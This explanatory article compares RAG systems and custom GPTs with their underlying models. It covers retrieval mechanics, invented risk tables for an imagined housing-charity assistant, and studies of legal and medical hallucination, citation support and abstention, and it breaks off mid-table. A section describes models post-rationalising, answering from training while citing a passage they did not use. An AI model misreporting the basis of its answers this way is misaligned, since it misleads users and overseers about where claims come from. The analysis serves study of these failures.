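# How retrieval-augmented generation and custom GPTs change the risks of the model beneath them

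## What documents and instructions add to a language model

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. A custom GPT is a version of OpenAI's chat service, ChatGPT, that someone has configured for a particular purpose with written instructions, uploaded files and optional tools. A custom GPT with uploaded files is also a small RAG system. Both turn a general model into a product without further training, and many people who use a language model at work or on an organisation's website use it in a form like these.

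Neither retrieval-augmented generation nor a custom GPT changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to a given input. Both change the input by adding documents or instructions, so a product can be more or less accurate and safe than the model inside it. These additions can make the same model more accurate on one kind of question and less careful on another. They also make new failures possible, such as the leak of an uploaded file.

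### The model, the product and what lies between them

People use "the model" to mean three different things. A raw pretrained model is a network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. The provider, the company that trains and supplies the model, then trains it further to answer, follow instructions and decline requests that the provider considers harmful. The result is the underlying model, the chat model on which others build. The deployed system is what users interact with, and it combines the underlying model with a deployment layer. The deployment layer is everything that surrounds the model without changing its weights (instructions, documents, search, tools, filters). The builder is the person or organisation that writes the instructions and chooses the documents and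 tools.

Product documentation often calls the underlying model the "base model", but researchers often use that term for a raw pretrained model. Confusing the two can spoil a comparison. Almost any product looks safe next to a raw model, because the difference includes the provider's safety training, not just what the builder added. Isolating the effect of the added documents and instructions requires comparing the product with the same underlying model without them.

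In an invented example, a housing charity advises tenants by telephone, but the line is always busy. A caseworker who cannot program sets up an assistant and instructs it to use plain English, discuss only housing matters, and direct anyone who faces eviction within the week to the telephone line. The caseworker gives it the charity's leaflets on deposits, repairs, arrears and notice periods (one of them several years old), some template letters, and the staff handbook, which includes the caseworkers' direct numbers. The assistant can also search the web and book appointments in the charity's calendar. It should be compared with an ordinary chat with the same underlying model, where any tenant could ask the same questions.

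### How retrieval works

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into passages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million separate passages of 100 words each. Short passages let the search pick out the relevant paragraph of a long document, but splitting can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the charity's leaflet gives a deadline for returning a deposit at the end of one passage and the exception for disputed deposits at the start of the next, the search may find only the deadline.

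The retriever ranks passages by how well they match the question. An older family of methods counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. In a simple version, a word that occurs in n of N passages has the weight log(N/n), and a passage's score is the sum of the weights of the words it shares with the question. Suppose the charity's store has 1,000 passages, of which 500 contain "landlord", 100 contain "deposit" and 10 contain "mould". With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 0.3, 1 and 2. A tenant asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit because of mould. A passage about getting a landlord to treat mould scores 2.3, and a passage about what a landlord may deduct from a deposit scores 1.3. The passage about treating mould ranks first, though the tenant asked about the deposit. Practical formulas also count repetitions and correct for length, but they still only match words.

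Vector similarity is meant to match text by meaning. A smaller neural network, called an encoder, converts each passage into a long list of numbers (a vector). It is trained to give similar vectors to questions and the passages that answer them. The retriever converts the question in the same way and computes its inner product with each passage, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A tenant's message saying "they won't give me my money back" shares no useful word with a leaflet headed "Return of tenancy deposits", but their vectors may still be similar. Vector search does worse when the exact string matters, such as a form number, so many products also run a keyword search and merge the rankings.

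The retriever then keeps the k highest-scoring passages. Lewis and colleagues set k to 5 or 10 in training. Neither score measures whether a passage is true, is current, or contains the answer. Unless the builder sets a minimum score, the retriever returns k passages for every question, even when the store contains nothing relevant.

Finally the program joins the passages to the question. In today's products this usually means pasting all k of them into one input. The original system was more elaborate. It joined each passage to the question separately, had the model compute the probability of an answer y for each such pair, and took a weighted average:

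p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the k best passages z

Here x is the question, and the weight p(z | x) is proportional to the exponential of the inner product. If two passages have inner products of 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. If an answer has probability 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second, its overall probability is the weighted average, about 0.71. The paper also tested a variant that averages again at every word, so one answer can draw on several passages.

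The gains were large for the time. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, the best version gave the exact expected answer 44.5% of the time. A model with 11 billion parameters and no documents managed 34.5%, although the generator in the RAG system had only 400 million. Those were two different models, so a more direct test of what documents add compared the generator with retrieval to the same kind of generator trained without it. Human evaluators judged 452 pairs of quiz clues, one from each system, and found the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the plain version in 7.1%. Both were factual in another 17%. In the remaining third or so, retrieval was not enough to produce a clue that the evaluators judged factual.

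Retrieval adds a source of information but does not replace the model's memory. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer to a Natural Questions item, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time, using information its weights had stored in training. A reader of the charity's assistant therefore cannot tell from the prose alone whether a sentence comes from a leaflet or from the model's memory. Knowing the source would still not show whether the leaflet supports the sentence.

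### Two lines of notation

A compact way to write the comparison is

r = G(i + D + q)

for the deployed system, beside

r = G(i′ + q)

for the ordinary chat. G is the underlying model, with the same weights in both lines, and r is its response. The question is q, the retrieved passages are D, and i stands for the instructions in force, which the product supplies as a system prompt, text that the model processes before the user's message. The ordinary chat has instructions too, usually the provider's own, and i′ stands for those. The sign "+" means joined text. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) has the same picture in other letters: generation is a function from an input to an output, and retrieval enriches the input.

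The notation leaves out the earlier turns of a conversation and shows a single response r, though models usually produce a slightly different response each time. D depends on both the question and the document store, so anyone who can alter the store can alter the response without touching the model or the instructions. The boundary marked by "+" is weak because the model receives everything as one sequence, even though products mark off instructions from other text and providers train models to rank some instructions above others.

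The two lines also differ in both the instructions, i, and the documents, D. If the charity's assistant gives worse advice on some subject than the ordinary chat, the cause may be the leaflets or the instruction to keep answers short. Running the assistant with its instructions but without its documents, G(i + q), separates the two effects.

### The parts of a custom GPT

OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* describes the fields a builder fills in, most of which fit this notation. The table sorts them by whether they work through prompting (text that tells the model what to do) or retrieval (text that the system looks up as needed).

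| Part | What it does | Prompting or retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Set behaviour, tone and limits in every conversation | Prompting (i) |
| Conversation starters | Offer the user ready-made questions | Prompting, through q |
| Knowledge | Up to 20 files of reference material, each up to 512 MB | Retrieval (D) |
| Web search | Finds current pages on the open web | Retrieval, from a store the builder did not assemble |
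| Code Interpreter & Data Analysis | Runs calculations and draws charts | Neither; the results join the input |
| Image generation | Makes pictures from text | Neither |
| Apps | Connect to services through the user's own accounts | Retrieval when they search, action when they change something |
| Actions | Connect to outside interfaces that the builder defines | The same |

OpenAI advises builders to keep rules out of the knowledge files. Instructions are present in every conversation, whereas text in a file reaches the model only when the system looks it up. If the charity's rule against giving out caseworkers' direct numbers appears only in the staff handbook, a question may lead the system to retrieve the page with the numbers but not the page with the rule.

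Apps and actions deserve more caution than the rest because they can send information out as well as bring it in. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says that apps can search connected services and create or update information in them. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* warns that a GPT may send relevant parts of a user's input to the outside service, and that OpenAI doesn't audit or control what the service does with them. A single GPT can use apps or actions but not both. The charity's assistant uses an action for its calendar. In a managed workspace, the shared account of a company or school, GPTs can use actions only with internet domains that the workspace's owners have approved, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*.

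The layer also removes personal context. OpenAI says that custom GPTs do not use a person's saved memory, custom instructions or previous conversations. A tenant who has told ChatGPT about a disability or a pending court date may get an answer in ordinary chat that takes this into account, but would have to repeat it to the charity's assistant. The baseline i′ is therefore not empty, and a fair test has to state what it contains. The test also has to state which model was used, since users may be able to switch models within a GPT and OpenAI moves GPTs to a similar current model when it retires an old one.

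### Why this is different from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. This changes the weights, so the charity would be using a different function, G*, instead of G, and every response could differ, even to questions unrelated to housing. In contrast, documents affect a response only when the retriever selects them, and instructions apply only within the product that contains them. Removing both leaves the original model unchanged.

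The difference is clearest when a fact changes. The charity can correct a notice period in a RAG system by replacing a leaflet, whereas correcting it in the weights means training the model again and checking that the old figure does not resurface. Lewis and colleagues gave this as a main motive for their design, and showed that replacing the document index updated what the system could answer. However, they also fine-tuned the generator together with the part of the retriever that encodes questions, leaving the document encoder fixed. Most products now called RAG skip this step and give passages to a chat model that was not trained for the particular document store. The 2020 results therefore show what retrieval can do for a model trained to use it, and apply only loosely to present products.

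Fine-tuning can weaken the provider's safety training because it changes the model's weights, where that training is stored. Adding a document leaves the weights unchanged, but it can give the model an input unlike those on which the provider trained and tested it. Only experiments can show how well the safety training works on such inputs.

### Measuring the difference

A risk profile records how often and how badly a system fails in each category of harm or error, for a stated set of users and questions. Its simplest form is a table of failure rates. If the deployed system fails on a share F(c) of the questions in category c, and the ordinary chat fails on a share F′(c) of the same questions, then the added documents and instructions change the failure rate by F(c) − F′(c).

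The figures below are invented. They suppose 250 test questions in each category.

| Category of failure | Ordinary chat | Charity's assistant | Effect of the layer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a tenancy rule wrongly | 24% | 8% | −16 |
| Makes up an answer that no source supports | 10% | 18% | +8 |
| Helps with a harmful request | 2% | 6% | +4 |
| Reveals private details from a file | 0% | 4% | +4 |
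| Average | 9% | 9% | 0 |

The layer removed two thirds of the errors about tenancy rules but made every other category worse, so the average did not change. The ordinary chat's figure in the last category is necessarily zero, since it has no files to reveal.

Weighting the categories by how often they come up can still hide a higher risk in one of them. If 94% of real questions concern tenancy rules and 2% fall into each of the other categories, the average failure rate drops from about 23% to about 8%. The charity could truthfully report that its assistant fails a third as often as the plain model, even though the assistant is three times as likely to help someone trace a former partner's new address. Failure rates also don't measure severity. A wrong notice period may cost a tenant a month's rent, while a disclosed address may do far more harm, possibly to somebody who never used the assistant.

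Even within a single category, documents can correct some answers and spoil others, and the error rate shows only the net change. A fall from 24% to 8% on 250 questions means 60 errors before and 20 after. The leaflets may have corrected 40 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 55 and spoiled 15, with all 15 traceable to the leaflet that is several years out of date. The charity can distinguish these cases only by comparing the answers question by question, and in the second case it should replace the outdated leaflet.

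### Where the products stand in December 2026

OpenAI and Google are both retiring the products that popularized this kind of assembly. OpenAI launched custom GPTs in late 2023. When it opened a public store for them in January 2024, it said there were more than 3 million, according to Januschewsky's *Custom GPTs abgeschaltet* (2026), though an outside estimate a few weeks later put the number active in the store at about 159,000. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) presented shared agents for teams as "an evolution of GPTs" and promised an easy conversion. By September, the company had chosen plugins as the replacement. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Discontinuing Custom GPTs and Moving to Plugin Architecture* (2026) reported in October that the new design would span ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

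Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs, and affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability on 26 October. OpenAI plans to retire existing GPTs on 11 December 2026, but later for workspaces with an approved deferral and those under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. In late October, OpenAI's help pages gave the later date as 11 February 2027, but Januschewsky, who reviewed the company's guidance on 7 December, reports 28 February.

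When a custom GPT is migrated to a plugin, its instructions become a "skill", its knowledge files become reference files, and its connected apps carry over. Its custom actions, chosen model and sharing settings do not. The charity would keep its leaflets and house rules but lose calendar booking until somebody rebuilt the connection. Its tenants would also lose access, at least for a time, because new plugins start private. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* cautions that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to its replacement.

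Google introduced Gems in 2024 as "custom versions of Gemini", its chat model (Li, 2026, *Gemini app replacing Gems with skills in November*). Their replacements, called Skills, began to reach Workspace customers on 5 October 2026 and the Gemini app on 13 October, according to the timetable in McNeal (2026), *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills*. Gems on personal accounts became read-only on 17 November and disappear on 17 December, while Workspace accounts keep them until at least March 2027 and Education accounts until June (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*). Instructions, descriptions, sharing permissions and supported files carry over into draft Skills, but several file types and built-in tools do not. Attachments are limited to 100 MB in total.

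Researchers have mostly measured the older products, but their findings remain relevant to the successors, which still combine instructions, files and connections. The successors differ in two important ways. First, Siddiqui reports that files a Skill takes from Google Drive update in real time, so the document store can change after the builder has tested it, without any edit to the Skill. Second, the layer can now come from more than one builder. A user had to open a custom GPT or call it up by name to apply its instructions, but ChatGPT applies installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, and a Gemini user can stack several Skills in one chat. A tenant who has installed the charity's plugin and a letting agent's plugin may therefore receive a response of the form G(i₁ + i₂ + D₁ + D₂ + q), a combination that neither builder has tested.

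## Whether answers drawn from documents are true and properly cited

A RAG system usually attaches citations to its answers, as links or numbers that point to retrieved passages. A citation doesn't guarantee that the answer is true or that it came from the named source, though a reader may assume both. It therefore helps to separate four properties that an answer may have.

### Truth, grounding, support and use

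An answer is true if it matches the facts, which for a tenant's question means the law on the day it is asked. It is grounded if the retrieved passages, taken together, support its claims, whether or not those passages are correct. A citation supports a claim if the specific passage it points to backs that claim. The model used the cited passage if its answer depended on what the passage contained.

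Suppose the charity's staff handbook gives tenants 28 days to dispute a deduction from their deposit. The law has since cut this to 14 days. The charity updated its deposits leaflet but forgot the handbook. If a tenant asks the assistant how long they have to object, any of the following could happen.

| Answer | True | Grounded | Citation supports it | Model used the cited passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
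| "28 days", read in the handbook, citing the handbook | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "14 days", remembered from training, citing the handbook, the only passage found | Yes | No | No | No |
| "14 days", read in the leaflet, citing the handbook | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "14 days", remembered from training, citing the leaflet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "28 days to leave the property", misread from the handbook, citing the handbook | No | No | No | Yes |

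The first answer is the most dangerous of the five. It has three of the four properties, but a tenant who relies on it and objects in the third week will be too late. A test that compares answers only with the retrieved passages would pass this answer and fail the second, even though the second is correct.

A source can be up to date and still not apply. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, because the source must also have authority for the place, date and court in question. For example, a leaflet on tenancy deposits in England might match a Scottish tenant's question almost word for word but describe the wrong law.

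Researchers call many of these failures hallucinations, but they define the term differently. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) counts an answer as hallucinated if it is false or if it cites a source that does not support it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The handbook's 28 days would be a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. Percentages from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

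### Errors that retrieval removes and errors that it adds

Retrieval should help most where the model's own knowledge is missing, vague or out of date. It can correct the kind of mistake the handbook contains. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool from LexisNexis, whether a six-year time limit applied to certain claims by employees who say they were fired in retaliation. The question was based on a court case decided before Congress amended the statute. The tool identified the mistaken premise and cited the current section.

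That question was one of 202 in a test of commercial legal tools. The researchers publicly registered the questions before the evaluation so that they could not pick them to suit the results. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned differences between jurisdictions or changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion. In the spring of 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and graded the answers by hand. They called an answer incomplete if it was a refusal or had no citation for its key claims.

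| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a source that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI, but mostly because it completed so few answers. Nearly half of the answers it completed were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI.

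All three tools did better than GPT-4 without documents, which had a rate of 43% according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). This comparison probably overstates the tools' advantage, because Magesh and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, and a model that rarely hedges has more chances to be wrong. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but the vendors disclose too little about their systems for outsiders to compare each tool with its own underlying model. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates do not represent ordinary legal work.

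The lower half of the table is more useful for understanding RAG because it shows the stage at which errors probably arose. A faulty answer can have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which extracts reached the model, so the attributions are informed guesses.

Poor retrieval often returns a passage that resembles the question without answering it. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Faulty reasoning often involves misreading the right passage. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised users' full ownership of what they made in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant,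 the game's operator.

Obsolete sources caused subtler errors. In one example, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that was still good law but described the older decision the test came from, so removing every overruled case from the store would not have prevented the error. Likewise, the charity could delete the handbook's page on deposits and still have a template letter that quotes the old deadline.

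A tool may state outdated law even when its sources are up to date. Ask Practical Law AI gave the same abandoned test and cited three articles that all discussed its reversal, including one that mentioned the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* in its title. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, citing the judgment that had struck it down.

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". In these examples the links led to real documents, so the claim was true in the narrowest sense. A fabricated case is easy to expose because a search for its name finds nothing, but someone has to read a real case to discover that an answer misstates its holding.

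### The same model with and without documents

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison. It tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the same 200 questions with and without retrieved documents. Half the questions came from patients, and half were case descriptions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements about the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

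Retrieval slightly lowered the share of responses that the experts judged factual, from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. GPT-4o's drop is a net loss of 12 factual responses on 200 questions. The experts also agreed only moderately about factuality (0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the size of the loss is uncertain.

The reasons for this effect are clearer than its size. The retriever supplied 16 passages for every question, but only 21.8% of them contained anything that a good answer needed. For 31% of questions, none did. Even among the retrieved passages that the models cited, fewer than half were relevant. In one answer, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, apparently because a cited study had used that dose, though the study did not address safety. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever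 returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this material in its answer.

Irrelevant passages can also make a model leave out things it already knows. The researchers listed the facts that each answer had to include and checked whether the retriever had found support for them. When it had, and the model cited that support, Llama's coverage of the required facts rose from 51.9% without retrieval to 57.1% with it. When the retriever had found no support, coverage fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. Similarly, an assistant that retrieves a page on repairs could omit a warning about deadlines that it would have given a tenant without retrieval.

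Kim and colleagues then tried to repair the system. They had the model reason about each question to write a better search, and they trained a filter to discard irrelevant passages. On 2,374 exam-style questions, the repaired version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine models tested. It also raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 6.6 percentage points over no retrieval. Stronger models had less to gain. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.6 points on these questions and by 5.0 points on published clinical cases. The repairs recovered most of the loss but left the model about a point below its score without documents, a difference that could be due to chance.

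A likely explanation, which Kim and colleagues also favour, is that strong models have already learned most of the established medicine in textbooks and public papers. More passages on the same subjects add little and sometimes mislead them. The benchmarks contained few facts that no model could have learned, such as a hospital's own protocol or last month's guideline, so the results are not evidence against using retrieval for those. The charity's assistant needs both kinds of knowledge. Its leaflets may add little to what a strong model knows about long-settled housing law, but they are essential for a recent change or the charity's own opening hours.

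Results for web search look better at first. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 starting questions in four fields, had another model write two follow-up questions in each conversation, and required citations for factual claims in every field except coding. An automated judge opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked a sample of the claims against them. In a trial on about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human readers 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. The table gives failure rates for two models current at the start of 2026.

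| | Claude Opus 4.5, without search | Claude Opus 4.5, with search | GPT-5.2 thinking, without search | GPT-5.2 thinking, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

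Search cut the average failure rate by half for one model and by more than a quarter for the other, but each model also got slightly worse in one field. The risks change unevenly, as they did for the charity's imagined assistant, and the pattern differs between the two models.

The medical row may be compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that retrieval reduced accuracy, because the two studies measure different properties. Kim and colleagues' experts judged whether the answers were factual, while Fan and colleagues' judge checked whether a cited source supported each claim. Under the second measure, a correct statement about a guideline counts as a failure if the model attributes it to the wrong document, and a model without search has to produce its sources from memory. Much of the improvement may therefore be in the citations, with a smaller improvement, or none, in the truth of the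 answers.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted two types of failure separately. In the first, the cited work did not exist or the model got its details wrong. Search reduced this from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. In the second, the source did not support the claim. Search reduced this from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

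Fan and colleagues suggest the cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model then has only a paper's title and a few lines of summary, which is enough to cite the paper but not to report its details. The same thing can happen with a document store when the retriever returns a heading and an opening sentence but not the paragraph containing the relevant details.

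Online search does not make every model less likely to cite sources that don't exist. *GhostCite* (2026) measured invalid citations from 13 models and found rates from 14% to 95%. Turning on search had no consistent effect across models. A search feature is therefore little evidence that a product's references are valid unless someone has tested that product.

News answers have a similar weakness. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Attributions were missing, misleading or incorrect in 31% of answers, and 20%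 had major errors of accuracy. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributed largely to poor sourcing. The study did not test the same models without access to the news, so it can't show how search affected their answers. The EBU and BBC noted improvements since an earlier BBC study but warned that the two sets of results were not directly comparable.

SourceCheckup, a test of medical citations, measured whether the sources that models cited supported their individual statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a valid link did not guarantee that the source fully supported the statement, even when the model used retrieval. The article also raises the question of whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. A blog post may support the sentence that cites it but still be a poor basis for changing a prescription.

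The length of an answer also matters, because each additional claim is another chance to go wrong. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured failures both per claim and per answer. They combined two retrievers with four models and asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. With keyword search, GPT-5 failed on only 1.5% of its claims about data protection, yet 20.1% of its answers contained at least one failure. If each of m claims fails independently with probability p, an answer contains at least one failure with probability

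1 − (1 − p)^m

GPT-5's answers averaged about 18 claims. With p = 0.015 and m = 18, the formula gives 24%, close to the measured figure. The same arithmetic may explain part of the difference between the commercial legal tools, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. Many builders instruct the model to keep answers short, which should lower the share of answers with an error even if each claim is just as likely to be wrong.

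Changing the retriever alone had a large effect on how often answers failed. When Das and colleagues replaced keyword search with vector search, the share of GPT-5's data protection answers with a failure rose from 20.1% to 36.2%, while GPT-4's fell from 30.9% to 20.1%. Neither retriever was better for both models, so a builder who switches to a newer model can't assume that the old search settings still suit it. The paper also tries to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from those it doesn't support. For several systems, however, it reports more answers with contradictions than answers with either fault. This is impossible if both counts use the same labels, so that breakdown is best set aside.

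The studies disagree about questions that contain a mistake, such as a tenant asking what to do "now that my 28 days have started". Das and colleagues found high failure rates when legal experts wrote such questions. In the commercial test, accuracy was highest on these questions. Part of the reason may be that Magesh and colleagues accepted a refusal to answer them as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant sources.

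### Citations that the model did not use

A citation can support a true claim and still misrepresent where the claim came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalisation for cases where the model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a passage that fits. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked a genuine link to the answer.

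That figure was a maximum, and later work points to a lower rate. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with a control that they considered missing from the earlier method. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents, all trained from one model by a method that rewards correct final answers. None was more faithful than that model, and one was slightly less faithful. This is unsurprising, because the reward depends on the answer and not on whether the citation is faithful.

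Some products may be designed to write the text first and add citations afterward. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the tool added citations in a second pass and left out any case that Westlaw's database flagged as overruled. If so, a feature meant to keep overruled cases out of the citations also removed the reader's best clue that a statement relied on one.

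Even when a tenant gets the right deadline, the charity should care where it came from. If the assistant gives "14 days" from its training but cites the leaflet, it appears to have used the leaflet. When the law changes again and the charity updates the leaflet, the assistant may still give "14 days" and cite a page that now has a different deadline. Replacing a file can correct an answer without retraining the model, but only if the model uses the file. The charity can test this by changing the number in a private copy of the leaflet and asking again. If the answer stays the same, it did not come from the leaflet.

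### Whether links help readers catch mistakes

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust. They recruited 303 people online, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, these were the top results of a web search for the answer's text, and for others they were random links from earlier participants' questions. ChatGPT had not used any of these pages, even the relevant ones, to write its answers.

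On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, citations added 0.39 points, but random ones reduced that gain by 0.27, leaving trust about 0.13 points higher than with no citations. These figures support the claim in the paper's summary that even random citations raised trust, though the effect was small. When participants had checked the random citations, trust was no higher than for answers without any.

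This last result supports a common defence of citations, that they let careful readers catch errors. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, a doctor described preferring the search assistant Perplexity because its sources can be checked. Doctors have the training to recognise a weak source, and links show them which sources to check. Citations therefore help protect experts who have time to use them.

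Fewer than half of the people shown citations in the experiment ever looked at one, and participants looked at the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Looking meant holding the mouse over the citation number until the web address appeared, which is enough to notice a link to an unrelated site but not to tell whether the answer misrepresents the source. People shown random citations checked less often than people shown relevant ones. People who checked trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

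People with professional reasons to check an AI tool's answers also skip checking them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The paper also cites a public tracker of court cases in which AI hallucinations came up, which had 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total does not show how many cases involved tools with retrieval, and growing use of AI could account for much of the rise in cases.

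Opening the link every time would not be enough to protect the charity's tenant from all the errors in the five possible answers. The tenant would catch the misreading in the last row, because the handbook's 28 days have nothing to do with leaving the property. But the false answer in the first row would seem correct, since the handbook does give 28 days. In the second and third rows the assistant has the right deadline but cites the handbook, and a careful tenant who sees the contradiction may well trust the charity's own document over the assistant and end up believing the wrong deadline. The tenant would need to know when the charity last revised the page, which a bare link does not show.

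## What happens when the documents lack the answer or contradict the model

A tenant asks the charity's assistant how long a landlord has to return a deposit, and the retriever finds a page on disputing deposit deductions that doesn't give the deadline. The model can say it found no answer, give a deadline it learned in training, or guess one from the page. If the page gives a deadline but the model learned a different one, the model has to favour one of them. Many of the errors in law and medicine described earlier began in one of these two situations.

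### Relevant passages and sufficient passages

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved passages sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from them. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, by co-authors Rashtchian and Juan (2025), gives the example of a question asking which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient, while one that only explains that a 404 error means the server can't find a page is highly relevant but insufficient.

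Like grounding, sufficiency does not require truth, so the handbook's outdated 28 days would count as sufficient. A system can therefore check for sufficiency before it answers, without having the right answer to compare against, but the check cannot catch a false document. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless they also contain a way to choose between them. If the retriever returns both the handbook's 28 days and the leaflet's 14, a revision date on each page may show which is current.

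To test whether a program could make this judgement, Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and passages. They made the pairs deliberately difficult, often by using passages that named the right person or place without answering the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time. They then used it to label larger test sets. It labelled the passages sufficient for 77.4% of questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the supporting web pages, but for only 44.6% in Musique, where each answer requires combining several facts.

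### How often models answer anyway

When the retrieved passages are insufficient and the model doesn't know the answer, it should abstain, meaning decline to answer for lack of evidence rather than because the request is harmful. Joren and colleagues found that adding passages made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is desirable because some passages supplied the answer. But Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly when the passages were insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions for which retrieval fell short. Those questions may be harder, so the passages probably caused only part of the increase.

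The two situations combine into one error rate:

error rate = P(sufficient) × error rate when sufficient + P(insufficient) × error rate when insufficient

Abstentions do not count as errors here. The calculation is possible for five models, using the 115 hand-labelled pairs. People judged the passages sufficient in 54.8% of those pairs and insufficient in 45.2%. The last two columns are calculated from the formula.

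| Model | Wrong when sufficient | Wrong when insufficient | Wrong overall | Share of errors from insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 26% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 18% | 90% |
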